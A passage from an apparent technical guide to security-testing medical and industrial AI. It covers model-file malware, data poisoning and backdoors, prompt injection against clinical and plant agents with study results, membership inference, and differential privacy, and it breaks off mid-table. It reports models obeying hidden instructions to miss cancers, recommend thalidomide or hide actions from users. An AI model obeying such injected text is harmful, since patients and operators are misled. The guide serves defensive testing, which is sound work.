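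Average performance across all hospitals can hide harm to one of them. On heart disease data, a subtle attack left the worst-served honest hospital almost unaffected under plain averaging, but lowered its performance by 9.5 points under the median. Each hospital should therefore test the joint model on its own patients. Malkani's attacks were meant to lower accuracy, and neither study tested the median, trimmed mean or Multi-Krum against a backdoor, so a coordinator should not assume these rules would block one.

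### Model files from outside

Opening a model file can be dangerous because many developers save models with pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone opens the file. *PickleBall* (2025) reports that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use it. Researchers have found files there that steal passwords or give an outsider remote control of the computer. People still download repositories with pickle models more than 2.1 billion times a month. PyTorch, a widely used ML library, has a safer loader, but it blocks 15% of those repositories, which gives users a reason to switch it off.

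Avoiding pickle reduces this risk but does not remove it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes exploitable flaws in how two other libraries, Keras and Skops, load model files. The hospital or plant should patch the loading software as it would any other software, and open each new file on an isolated machine first.

Scanners for model files vary greatly. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested three scanners on 70 malicious and 65 harmless groups of artificial files.

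| Scanner | Reached a verdict | Malicious groups flagged | Harmless groups flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 67 of 135 | 22 of 70 | 0 of 65 |
| Fickling | 110 of 135 | 60 of 70 | 50 of 65 |
| ModelAudit | 135 of 135 | 70 of 70 | 60 of 65 |

ModelScan's F1 score was 1.0 because every verdict it gave was correct, but it gave no verdict on 48 malicious groups. ModelAudit found every malicious group, but its F1 score would be only 0.70 because of false alarms. Many of those alarms concerned files that could run code but did nothing harmful, and a cautious hospital might reject such files anyway. An assessor should count "no verdict" as a failed scan. A site that installs only a few models a year can check ModelAudit's alarms by hand.

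These scanners look for unsafe code, so they can miss harmful values in a file's otherwise ordinary parameters. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes PoisonGPT, an open language model edited to spread misinformation about chosen subjects and posted on Hugging Face as a demonstration. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) planted a false claim about a drug in a medical model, and the error spread into related answers.

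The supplier of a hosted model can change its parameters without telling anyone. If the weekly test inputs suggested earlier start to give different answers, the customer should repeat the acceptance test, but a backdoored update could leave all those answers unchanged. Contracts should therefore require notice of every model change, and preferably let the customer keep using the old version until it has tested the new one.

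### The checks in order

The assessor first checks provenance, the record of where every dataset, label, base model and adapted prompt came from. A bill of materials can supply part of this record. The assessor looks harder wherever the record has gaps. A complete record does not rule out tampering, because a known hospital or trusted supplier can unknowingly pass on bad data.

Hashes reveal later changes to a file, and signatures also show who vouched for it. The plant should hash each historian export on the day it is created, and the hospital should hash prompts and other add-ons as well as the base model. In the attack by Khan and colleagues, the base model's hash would have matched because the backdoor was in the prompt. Neither hashes nor signatures reveal tampering that happened before they were made.

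The write-access review lists every person and account that can change training records, labels or model files, and compares the list with the logs. It often leads to the easiest fix, which is to remove access that nobody needs. The review is weaker against tampering by people who need access for their work. Abtahi and colleagues note that radiology technicians, pathology staff and data analysts can all add training data as part of their jobs. Someone in one of these jobs who added Tamang's 47 images over six months would be adding only about two a week.

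In a label audit, an expert relabels a random sample without seeing the original labels. If 1% of the records are bad, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99^300). If 250 records in a million are bad, the chance is only 7%, and reaching 95% would take about 12,000 records. Even then, the expert might mistake a single tampered label for an honest error. It is more efficient to concentrate on recent additions, single contributors and cases where the model disagrees with the label than to sample at random. An audit also misses poisoned records whose labels are correct, such as a properly diagnosed scan with a trigger in the corner.

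In a retraining comparison, the engineer retrains the model without a suspect source. Having less data can itself change performance, so the engineer also needs a model trained without a random share of the same size. The raw drop can be misleading. In Malkani's heart data, accuracy under the unweighted median fell by about 19 points when the largest hospital attacked, and by the same amount when that hospital did not take part. Each version needs several training runs because results vary by chance. In Tamang's unpoisoned X-ray models, accuracy had a standard deviation of three points.

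A model trained without the suspect records can be used to predict their labels. Deliberately changed labels should then show up where the predictions and the recorded labels disagree. This is a better test than comparing the model's accuracy with that of a model trained on the suspect records, which will not expose a backdoor because both may do equally well on ordinary scans. The label test can fail if both models started from the same poisoned base model, or if the poisoned records are spread across every source.

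Trigger searches come last because they take the most expertise. Tamang tested two that examine a network's internal responses to its training images. One looks for images that lie far out along the direction in which their class varies most. The other splits each class into two groups and flags the smaller one if it is at most 35% of the class. On the chest X-rays, the grouping method found at least 99.5% of the poisoned images.

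On CIFAR-10, a collection of everyday photographs, both methods failed when Tamang poisoned 10% of the images. The grouping method found none of them, and the other method's AUROC was 0.545, close to chance, while the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. The 35% limit probably explains why the grouping method failed. Each class had about 5,000 images and the attack moved another 5,000 into one of them, so the poisoned images made up half of that class and no longer looked like a minority. An assessor should count the labels before running either search, because the count would have shown that one class had doubled in size.

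Both methods need the training data, which suppliers rarely hand over. They may also work less well on poisoned prompts, because Khan and colleagues found that images with their trigger did not form a separate group. Without the training data, a tester can add plausible marks, such as corner patches or scanner labels, to clean scans and see whether many diagnoses change to the same answer. This test could find a simple square like Tamang's, but it has almost no chance of reproducing a noise pattern that an attacker calculated for the whole image.

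## Testing language models and agents for hidden instructions

Developers train language models to follow written instructions, so an attacker can attack one by placing instructions where the model will read them, without tampering with its training as a backdoor requires. The consequences could be worse for agents, which are language models that can also operate other software. A security vendor's survey of 250 health officials, described in *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026), found that 28% of health organisations had agents in production, some of them without formal IT approval, and another 44% were piloting or testing new uses.

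### Why the model cannot keep text and instructions apart

When a doctor asks an AI assistant about a referral letter, the model receives the developer's instructions, the doctor's question and the letter as a single stream of text, and calculates the most likely next token from all of it. Any markers around the letter are tokens too, so their effect depends on what the model learned in training. The developer cannot block the letter's influence altogether, because the assistant needs the letter to answer the question.

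David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using those privileges. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that language models are inherently confusable.

Some attacks use false information instead of instructions. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) added false notes to patient cases, including one that attributed a wrong treatment to a consensus of specialists. When models that had followed a false note were asked separately whether the patient's findings supported it, they rejected the note in 84–89% of these cases. The models usually had the knowledge to spot the error but did not apply it when making the decision.

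### How the text gets in

Referral letters from outside clinics often arrive as files, and text that is invisible on the page can still reach the model when software extracts a file's contents. A scan can contain words in the image itself, where a radiologist expects a label, and hospitals often receive scans on disc from outside practices. In a plant, contractors type free text into maintenance tickets, and an assistant turns a week of tickets into a work order. An agent that looks up a pump manual on the web reads whatever the site's owner or an intruder has put on the page.

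Injected text may also affect people other than the first reader. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) examined a medical report application that kept one conversation open for all its users, so an injection in one user's request could retrieve another patient's report.

### Cancer images and the models that came later

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, ran 594 attacks on four models using images from 18 patients, all with a visible malignant lesion. The images included CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photographs and tissue slides. The researchers asked each model to describe the image and added an instruction to report the organ as healthy, which they placed in the accompanying text, in the image itself, or in the image shown before it.

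| Model | Lesions missed without an attack | Lesions missed with an injected instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint or tiny text worked about as well as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text was much less effective on the two Claude models. The middle column calls for caution, because no hospital should rely on a model that misses at least 17% of obvious cancers even without an attack.

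Later studies have tested newer models, though mostly on other material. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) used 100 surgical video clips. When a false caption appeared throughout the clip, accuracy fell from 74% to 22% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 80% to 50% for its successor Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 65% to 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini-high, and from 70% to 16% for Qwen 2.5-VL. Captions that falsely reported bleeding also cut Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on clips without bleeding from 70% to 3%.

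Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tried to make three flagship models recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. They succeeded in all five attempts on each of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The test covered only one text-based scenario. The attacker could also alter the patient's messages before they reached the model, which is more access than the writer of a referral letter has.

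Newer models therefore seem somewhat more resistant in some respects, but still not safe. None of these three studies covers the largest models on sale in late 2026, so a hospital has to test the exact version it uses.

### Summaries, second opinions and work orders

Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, hid a passage in 50 hospital discharge letters. The passage steered Gemma-3-27B towards a reassuring summary that did not mention disease. An automated judge that read only the summaries flagged two of the 50. Two physicians who judged a sample of the answers also flagged almost none of those that omitted findings. Under another attack, the same model recommended a particular blood pressure drug in all 50 cases, and the drug looked like an ordinary choice.

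Using several agents instead of one does not reliably protect against injected text. Sakib and colleagues tested systems in which several agents discuss a case, using 591 medical exam questions and eight kinds of injected passage. They counted how often a correct answer changed to the attacker's chosen wrong one. With Qwen3.8-27B, this happened in 28.7% of cases for a single model and 26.8% for a team called MDAgents. With Llama-3.3-70B, the team did worse than the single model (60.9% against 52.2%). Every agent reads the same injected passage, so the agents tend to make the same mistake instead of correcting each other.

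Success rates are also a poor measure of how badly a patient could be hurt. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), a benchmark of 9,697 clinical items, grades the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. When the injected text was in a retrieved document, 59.4% of Qwen-2.5-32B's answers reached grade 2 or higher, but only 1.6% reached grade 3. For a medical model, MMed-Llama-3-8B, the figures were 92.2% and 64.1%. The two models' rates therefore differ by a factor of about 1.6 at the lower threshold and about 40 at the higher one. Another language model did the grading, and the researchers counted its unreadable verdicts as unsafe, so the absolute rates are approximate.

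For industrial documents, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, ran 3,000 trials on tasks such as maintenance work orders, quality reports and safety data sheets. Injections succeeded in 65.1% of them. Three small open models followed between 84% and 90%, GPT-4o 55.8%, and a Claude Sonnet model 10.7%. (The paper calls it version 4.6 in one place and 5 in another, a reminder to record versions carefully.)

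Claude's average does not show how much its results varied by type of instruction. It almost never obeyed instructions to abandon its task or change the format, but it accepted 45% of those that replaced a true fact with a false one. GPT-4o accepted all of the false-fact instructions. Claude probably accepted these more often than the other types because a sentence that corrects a reading looks normal on a maintenance ticket. Watson and colleagues used synthetic documents and did not let the models control any equipment.

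### Drafting, ordering and changing a setpoint

The same hidden sentence can do very different amounts of damage in different assistants. Suppose a maintenance ticket contains false text about a dosing pump. An assistant that only drafts work orders may write that the pump passed its check, and an engineer can still notice the mistake before signing. An agent that can place orders may cancel the replacement part. If an agent can change the setpoint, the plant may start overdosing a chemical within seconds, and only a safety interlock or an alert operator can stop it. (In a medicine factory, the draft Annex 22 would rule out such an agent for critical uses.)

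David C recommends rating such systems by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. An agent that can read every patient's record and modify orders should get the same rating as an intruder who can do both, even if the agent normally does these things only when a doctor asks.

Kearns measured how much permissions matter by trying the same 40 attacks on two designs of the report application. The original design gave one agent every tool. The redesign split the work among several agents, built their prompts on the server and gave each agent a short list of permitted tools. Kearns tested both designs with five small models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

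| Aim of the injected text | Success, original design | Success, redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse a tool | 28% | 0% |
| Replace the report with other text | 40% | 0% |
| Disclose data or hidden settings | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Change the diagnosis, from a retrieved X-ray record | 48% | 20% |
| Change the diagnosis, from the patient's own record | 76.7% | 73.3% |

The redesign stopped the tool misuse in seven trials. In six of them, the model still tried to use the forbidden tool, but the software blocked it. Permissions could not prevent a wrong diagnosis, however, because writing diagnoses was the agent's job. An assistant that only drafts text is therefore safer than one that acts, but it still needs testing if people rely on its drafts.

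### A test plan

The assessor first marks, on the system map, every text source that an outsider or an employee with limited rights can write to. The assessor then lists the forbidden outcomes for each assistant, specifically enough that two people reading the same log would agree on whether one occurred.

| Assistant | Untrusted text | Forbidden outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises referrals | Letters, attachments, words in images | The summary omits an allergy or a serious diagnosis |
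| Places drug orders | The same, and retrieved drug information | Any order that the doctor did not request |
| Drafts work orders | Contractors' tickets, supplier manuals | A failed check appears as passed |
| Changes setpoints | Tickets, alarm comments, web pages | Any change that the engineer did not request |

Testers should use a copy of the system with simulated tools, so that a successful attack doesn't place a real order. They should vary the wording of the hidden text, the document that contains it and its position. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports that an injection succeeded in 12 of 20 trials when it was in the first tool result that an agent read, in two when it was in the third, and in none when it was in the fourth or fifth.

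Clean documents need as many trials as documents with injections. In the main experiment by Lee, Jun and colleagues, half of the follow-up answers in the opioid scenarios were still inappropriate after an injection, but 10 of 36 answers were also inappropriate in dialogues without one. Without those controls, the injection would have seemed to cause all of the errors.

#### From one attempt to many

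Because a language model's output varies, one failed attack proves little. Suppose a contractor can file 100 tickets, each with an independent 1% chance of making the plant's assistant record a failed check as passed. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 = 0.634, or about 63%

If a hidden instruction succeeds in 0.1% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is about 10%. If it succeeds in 5% of attempts, the chance is over 99%. The report should therefore give both the success rate per attempt and the chance of at least one success over the number of attempts in the threat model.

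Small tests cannot rule out rates like these. In the depth study, 20 trials produced no successes, but the 95% interval reached 16.1%. At that rate, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. As in the label audit, a 95% chance of detecting a problem that occurs 1% of the time requires about 300 trials.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If the assistant's settings make its output nearly deterministic, 100 copies of the same ticket amount to one attempt. An attacker who sees the results and rewrites the text each time can also succeed much more often than the formula predicts. *IterInject* (2026) tested this on four agent models with 248 cases each. The starting text worked in 19 of the 992 cases (2%). Repeated rewriting raised the total to 635 (64%), and the successful attacks needed about three versions on average. A test that tries each text once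 can miss nearly all of this risk, so some of the budget should go to a tester who sees each answer and revises the attack.

#### Counting partial successes

Some test outcomes fall between clear success and clear failure. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) describes 14,560 runs of an agent system. Two scoring methods gave similar rates of full success (5.6% and 5.3%) but different rates of partial success (2.0% and 7.3%). A hospital should decide beforehand what counts as partial success, for instance a drafted but unsent order, and have a clinician check a sample of the scores. Searching the output for a marker phrase is easy, but it may wrongly count a response as a successful attack when the model only quotes the phrase in a warning.

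### Defences and informed attackers

#### Filters and warnings

Sakib and colleagues compared seven existing defences with their own. The table gives the attack success rates against MDAgents for some of them.

| Defence | Qwen3.8-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| Warning in the prompt | 18.7% | 61.1% |
| Markers around the record | 27.8% | 62.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 (blocks suspicious records) | 18.7% | 36.3% |
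| PromptArmor (removes suspicious text) | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Check against the patient's findings | 3.7% | 7.4% |

PromptArmor looks for instructions, and it flagged none of the persuasive texts in two other benchmarks. David C also warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. In a hospital, an attacker could also exploit blocking to delay a patient's care, since a blocked record gets no answer.

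The last row shows the researchers' own defence, which separates the patient's findings from clinical opinions in the record, removes opinions that the findings do not support, and has the system decide again. Attackers who designed their text to defeat one of these steps succeeded in 3–14% of cases. Those who could rewrite their text up to five times after seeing the answer succeeded in 27–35%, compared with 54–84% without the defence. The defence does not check whether the findings are true, so a false laboratory value would get through.

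Hardening a prompt can increase harm. In tests by Lee, Jang and Choi, telling the model to put its developer's instructions above retrieved text cut the rate of severe harm from 7.8% to 1.6% for Qwen-2.5-72B, but raised the rate of at least moderate harm from 57.8% to 75.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. A supplier's result on one model is therefore weak evidence about another.

Hauke and colleagues instead monitored the model's internal state by translating it into words for an automated judge. The method exposed 49 of the 50 reassuring summaries, but only 7 of the 50 covert drug recommendations. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital using a hosted model usually lacks.

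#### Privileges and tools

Limits enforced by ordinary software are more dependable because they do not require the model to recognise an attack. If the software rejects any setpoint outside a safe range, an attacker who knows this cannot bypass the limit by persuading the model, and has to look for harmful setpoints within the range. A process engineer should set that range, and the test should include harmful values inside it.

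David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between two developers. An outside doctor can send a referral but cannot order drugs in the hospital, so an agent that has read the referral should not be able to order them either. This rule prevents some useful automation. Kearns describes a less restrictive design, CaMeL, which derives the agent's steps from the user's request so that retrieved text cannot change them. CaMeL solved most tasks in a general benchmark, with some loss of usefulness. Neither approach stops a false claim from ending up in a summary.

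A list of permitted tools can also fail if the tools change. Kearns's policy would block a new tool from a compromised server but would not detect that a permitted tool had started to behave differently.

#### Human approval

Approval works only if the person sees what the agent is about to do. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) shows that an agent can carry out an attacker's instruction, return to the user's task and leave no trace of it in its final reply. The approval screen should therefore take the drug, dose and patient directly from the pending order, not from the agent's description of it. When the agent summarises a letter, the doctor also needs to see the original, because the physicians in the study by Hauke and colleagues had little chance of noticing from the answer alone that something had been omitted.

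Reading every letter in full would remove most of the time saved, and busy staff may stop doing it. Preuveneers told Zorz that hospitals have learned people work around controls that get in their way. It is more realistic to require careful approval for a few dangerous actions, such as a new opioid order or a change to chemical dosing, and to let the agent do low-risk work without it. The assessor can test the approval step by adding known errors to a training system and counting how many the staff approve during a normal shift.

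## Testing whether a model leaks patient or plant data

The most common test for leaks is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. The harm depends on who else was in the data. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, give the example of a model that predicts whether cancer immunotherapy will work. All its training patients had cancer, so anyone who can show that a person's blood test was among the records learns that the person has cancer. If the model had been trained on every visitor to a large hospital, the same attack would reveal far less. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues more generally that an attack threatens privacy only if it reveals something new about a person.

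### Shadow models and the likelihood ratio

Models tend to be slightly more confident about records from their training data, but one high confidence score is weak evidence that a record was in that data, because the record may be easy to classify. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) introduced shadow models to address this problem. The attacker trains models to imitate the target, knowing which records each was trained on, and learns how their outputs differ between members and non-members. The attacker then uses those differences to infer whether a record was in the target model's training data.

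Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, refined this into a likelihood-ratio test for each record. The attacker trains many shadow models (256 in most of their experiments), half with the record and half without it. Each model's confidence p in the correct answer becomes a logit, log(p/(1 − p)), because logits roughly follow a normal distribution. The attacker fits one distribution to each half, queries the target model once, and calculates

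Λ = (density of the observed logit if the record was in training) / (density if it was not)

In this hypothetical example, the hospital's model is 97% confident about both patients, a logit of 3.5.

| | Rare finding | Common finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mean logit, shadow models trained with the scan | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Mean logit, shadow models trained without it | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Standard deviation in each half | 0.7 | 0.7 |
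| Likelihood ratio Λ at 3.5 | 456 | 1.07 |

The output is 456 times as likely if the first patient's scan was in the training data as if it wasn't, but it reveals almost nothing about whether the second patient's scan was. An attack that flagged every confidence above 95% would treat the two patients the same.

### A test on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members

Suppose a tester tries two attacks on the same model.

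| | Broad attack | Narrow attack |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 600 | 20 |
| Non-members flagged | 400 | 1 |
| Average accuracy | 60% | 51% |
| True-positive rate | 60% | 2% |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 0.1% |
| Flags that are correct | 60% | 95% |

The narrow attack's average accuracy is barely better than chance, but it identifies 20 patients with near certainty, while the broad attack identifies nobody with any confidence. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. On everyday photographs, a simple attack that used only the model's loss had an average accuracy of 59.4%, compared with 63.8% for the likelihood-ratio test. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the simple attack found essentially no members, while the likelihood-ratio test found 8.4% of them. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability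 Without Reference Models* (2025) adds that this measure fits the EU's data protection rules, where the criterion is whether someone is "reasonably likely" to single out a person.

A thousand non-members are too few to measure such a low false-positive rate. If the true rate were 0.3%, a sample of that size would still contain no false positives about 5% of the time. Ten thousand would be a better minimum.

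Testing on equal numbers of members and non-members also makes an attack look more accurate than it would be if members were rarer. If only one in 100 of the people an attacker checks was in the training data, there are 99,000 non-members for every 1,000 members. The narrow attack, which flags 2% of members and 0.1% of non-members, then flags 20 members and 99 non-members, so only 17% of its flags are correct. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) found a similar but smaller effect on photographs. Against a model trained to avoid overfitting, an average of 91% of flags were correct when 10% of the candidates were members, and 67% when 1% were. A report should state what share of candidates it assumes are members.

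### Patients hidden by the average

Knolle and colleagues measured the risk to each patient in seven clinical datasets, which included scans, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. They then calculated an AUROC for every record, which is the chance that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that was not:

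AUROC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

Here μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the logits, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the two-patient example, this gives 0.999 for the rare finding and 0.54 for the common one.

Across all records, the attacks did little better than chance, but every dataset contained a few patients with scores close to 1. Even the true-positive rate at a 0.01% false-positive rate did not adequately reflect the risk to these patients, because it also pools everyone's records. An assessor should therefore report both that rate and the number of patients who score above a fixed threshold, such as 0.95.

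Larger models exposed more people. On skin photographs, the share of patients above 0.95 rose from none with the smallest model to one in ten with a much larger one, which was also better at diagnosis. Unusual patients were at greater risk. Mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset.

These scores are less alarming than they first appear. If both distributions are normal with equal variance, an attacker facing an AUROC of 0.95 and accepting a 0.1% false-positive rate would detect the patient's membership only about 22% of the time. Each patient's score is also the highest among all their records, which tends to raise the scores of patients with many scans. When Askari and Golnari (2026) assigned membership at random in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, so that there was no real signal to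 find, one patient in a hundred still scored above about 0.61.

The attack needs no special hardware when it uses a single ready-made reference model. Knolle and colleagues attacked two public chest X-ray models this way and reached AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.65. However, the members and non-members came from different hospitals, so the scores may partly reflect differences between hospitals rather than whether a patient's data was used in training.

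### Recovering records from language models

Training-data extraction recovers the records themselves. The attacker prompts a language model, collects the text it generates, and looks for passages to which the model assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does. Rare passages are especially vulnerable, according to *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*.

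A classifier usually leaks less, because model inversion recovers only general features of a class, such as what the scans with one diagnosis have in common. Knolle and colleagues regard attackers who can read a model's parameters or training updates as a larger threat, but think careful deployment prevents that access. In federated learning, though, the coordinator receives the updates by design, so the threat model should include a dishonest coordinator.

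In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 patients of US family practices. They then asked it to write notes about particular patients, giving it different amounts of information.

| What the attacker knows | AUROC, abortion | AUROC, HIV |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, occupation and family details | 0.51 | 0.58 |
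| The same, with name and some medicines | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Name, birth date, last visit, doctor and practice | 0.91 | 0.82 |

An appointment reminder may contain most of the details in the last row. With those details, 95.9% of the generated notes repeated at least one long passage from the patient's real notes. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers compared these patients with similar ones outside the training data. The AUROC for the outside patients was 0.29 lower for abortion and 0.32 lower for HIV.

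Some of these results overstate the danger. About 36% of the memorised text was template wording, such as lists of normal findings. The AUROCs cover only notes that mentioned the diagnosis, which averaged about a third of notes for these two conditions. Nearly half of the test patients had each condition, while only 0.9% of the training patients had HIV, so a disclosure would be less reliable in an ordinary population. The model also had no later training as a chat assistant, and such training could make leaks either rarer or easier to provoke.

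Other results vary widely. Nemecek and Yun (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, report "limited but measurable" leakage from a model that answers questions about health records. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) identified about 75% of the medical conversations used to adapt a small Llama model and kept wrong flags below 10%. Half of the conversations in that test had been used to adapt the model.

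A developer can make a test for memorisation clearer by adding random information to the training data. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) adds a random label, A or B, to each patient's record before training. Because the label is unrelated to the patient, a model that predicts it better than chance must have memorised it. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) recommends similar checks on software that generates artificial patient records, because a good average score may hide that the software has memorised a few patients' data.

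### Copying the model

Model extraction requires query access, realistic inputs and enough answers to learn from. Four queries recover the simple ward model's weights and constant, so that copy is exact. Copying a deep network takes many more queries, and the result is only approximate. The attacker can then use the copy as a surrogate to prepare altered inputs in private.

An assessor can give the tester as many queries as the threat model allows, then report how often the copy and the original agree on new inputs and how often altered inputs prepared on the copy also fool the original. The second measure matters more for safety, since even a mediocre copy may be good enough to prepare an attack.

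### What a plant's model can give away

The leakage rates above come from patient data and public benchmarks, so they are a poor guide to industrial models, which could also leak different kinds of information. Someone with a copy of an anomaly detector could try out combinations of temperature, flow and timing until the ones it accepts outline a secret recipe. A maintenance model might reveal how hard a plant runs its machines. A language model trained on batch records could repeat them.

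The tester should hold out whole batches or production campaigns rather than single sensor readings. It rarely matters whether one reading was in the training data, and this is hard to test because the reading a second later is almost identical.

Property inference, which tries to learn facts about the training data as a whole, such as whether they include a certain recipe, is often closer to what a competitor wants. Carlini and colleagues mention a classifier trained on computer logs that could reveal whether the machines behind the logs had security patches, which would also help an intruder. A plant can test for this by training some shadow models with the recipe's batches and some without, then checking whether a tester can tell from a new model's outputs which group it belongs to. For a language model, engineers can insert a fictitious recipe into the training text and try to extract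 it from the trained model.

### Remedies and their cost

The easiest remedy is often to train a smaller model or train it for less time. Askari and Golnari added small classifiers to an existing X-ray model. A linear classifier and a larger neural network diagnosed about equally well (AUROC 0.772 and 0.766), but the attack's AUROC was 0.694 on the linear classifier and 0.907 on the network. Training the network for 5 passes through the data instead of 30 also lowered the attack's AUROC to 0.694. On a second dataset, with a different X-ray model, these changes reduced diagnostic AUROC by about 0.02. Jebreel and Sánchez reduced overfitting and started from a pretrained model, which cut the attack's true-positive rate on photographs from 10.3% to 0.5%, at a 0.1% false-positive rate, and raised the model's accuracy from 93.6% to 97.0%.

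Less detailed outputs don't change the model's accuracy, but they give clinicians less information. Rounding may also not protect the patients who most need protection. For the rare finding in the two-patient example, the average logits correspond to confidences of 98% and 73%, which remain far apart after rounding to the nearest 10%. Returning only "flag" or "no flag" hides more, but a radiology department that sorts its queue by score would lose the ranking.

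Query limits slow down attempts to copy a model. At 100 queries a day, an attacker who needs 10,000 would take 100 days, or 20 with five accounts. The limits do little against membership inference, which can work with a single query.

Differential privacy provides a mathematical guarantee. During training, the developer limits how far each record can move the parameters and adds random noise. For any set S of possible models,

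P(model in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε′ × P(model in S, without it) + δ

The privacy budget ε′ (usually written ε, but unrelated to the perturbation budget) sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. The guarantee limits an attack's true-positive rate to at most e^ε′ times its false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε′ = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the limit is about 0.27%, so the narrow attack would find at most about three members on average instead of 20. With ε′ = 8, the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing at that false-positive rate, although real attacks may still perform poorly.

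The differential privacy guarantee usually covers one record, but a patient may have contributed several. Five scans at ε′ = 1 can give the patient a total budget of about 5, which raises the limit from 0.27% to about 15%. Knolle and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced the risk, but some patients exceeded the record-level limit at ε′ = 1. They recommend calculating the guarantee per patient.

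The accuracy lost to privacy protection varies greatly. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) reproduces a result on census data in which accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% at ε′ = 0.1, with large variation between runs. That is a very strict privacy budget, and the data were not clinical. Knolle and colleagues are more optimistic, citing recent work in which strong privacy guarantees reduced performance only slightly. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) finds that, for medical images, the kind of data used for pretraining affects the loss more than the training method does.

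Privacy noise tends to reduce accuracy more for small patient groups because it has to be large enough to hide any one person, however few people share that person's condition. For a proportion at ε′ = 0.1, the typical noise is about 0.1 percentage points in a group of 10,000 patients and 10 points in a group of 100. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) cites several studies in which private training widened accuracy gaps for under-represented groups. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review, found that most studies report fairness at only one privacy level, so they cannot show at what level the harm begins.

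A hospital should train its model at several privacy budgets and compare missed diagnoses in each patient group. With only 40 cases in a group, though, a measured sensitivity of 85% has a margin of error of about 11 points. The patients most exposed to membership inference are often unusual cases, and the noise added for privacy is most likely to harm their diagnoses. For a rare-disease model, restricting access to a few named clinicians may be a better first step than adding enough noise to make the model safe for public use.

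## Rating the findings and checking the fixes

By this stage the assessor has results in different units. For example, a detector misses a quarter of attacks, a hidden instruction works in one of every hundred tickets, and an attacker can tell which patients' scans trained a model. Someone with a limited budget has to decide what to fix first.

### From a success rate to a risk

A success rate measures how often an attack works once someone can try it. The risk to the hospital also depends on the access the attacker needs, the chance that someone notices, and the harm the attack would cause. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns against ranking weaknesses by success rate alone. A reliable attack on an isolated chatbot may matter less than an unreliable one on an agent that can reach private documents or production systems.

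The chance of being noticed can matter as much as the success rate. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, exposes the attacker with probability d, and otherwise leaves the attacker free to try again. The chance of success before exposure is then

s / (s + d)

If a contractor's tickets fool the plant's assistant 1% of the time and nobody checks the tickets, a patient contractor will eventually succeed. If each ticket also has a 4% chance of exposing the contractor, the chance of succeeding before being exposed falls to 20%.

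The next table rates three hypothetical findings.

| Finding | Success in the test | Access needed | Would anyone notice? | Worst outcome | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
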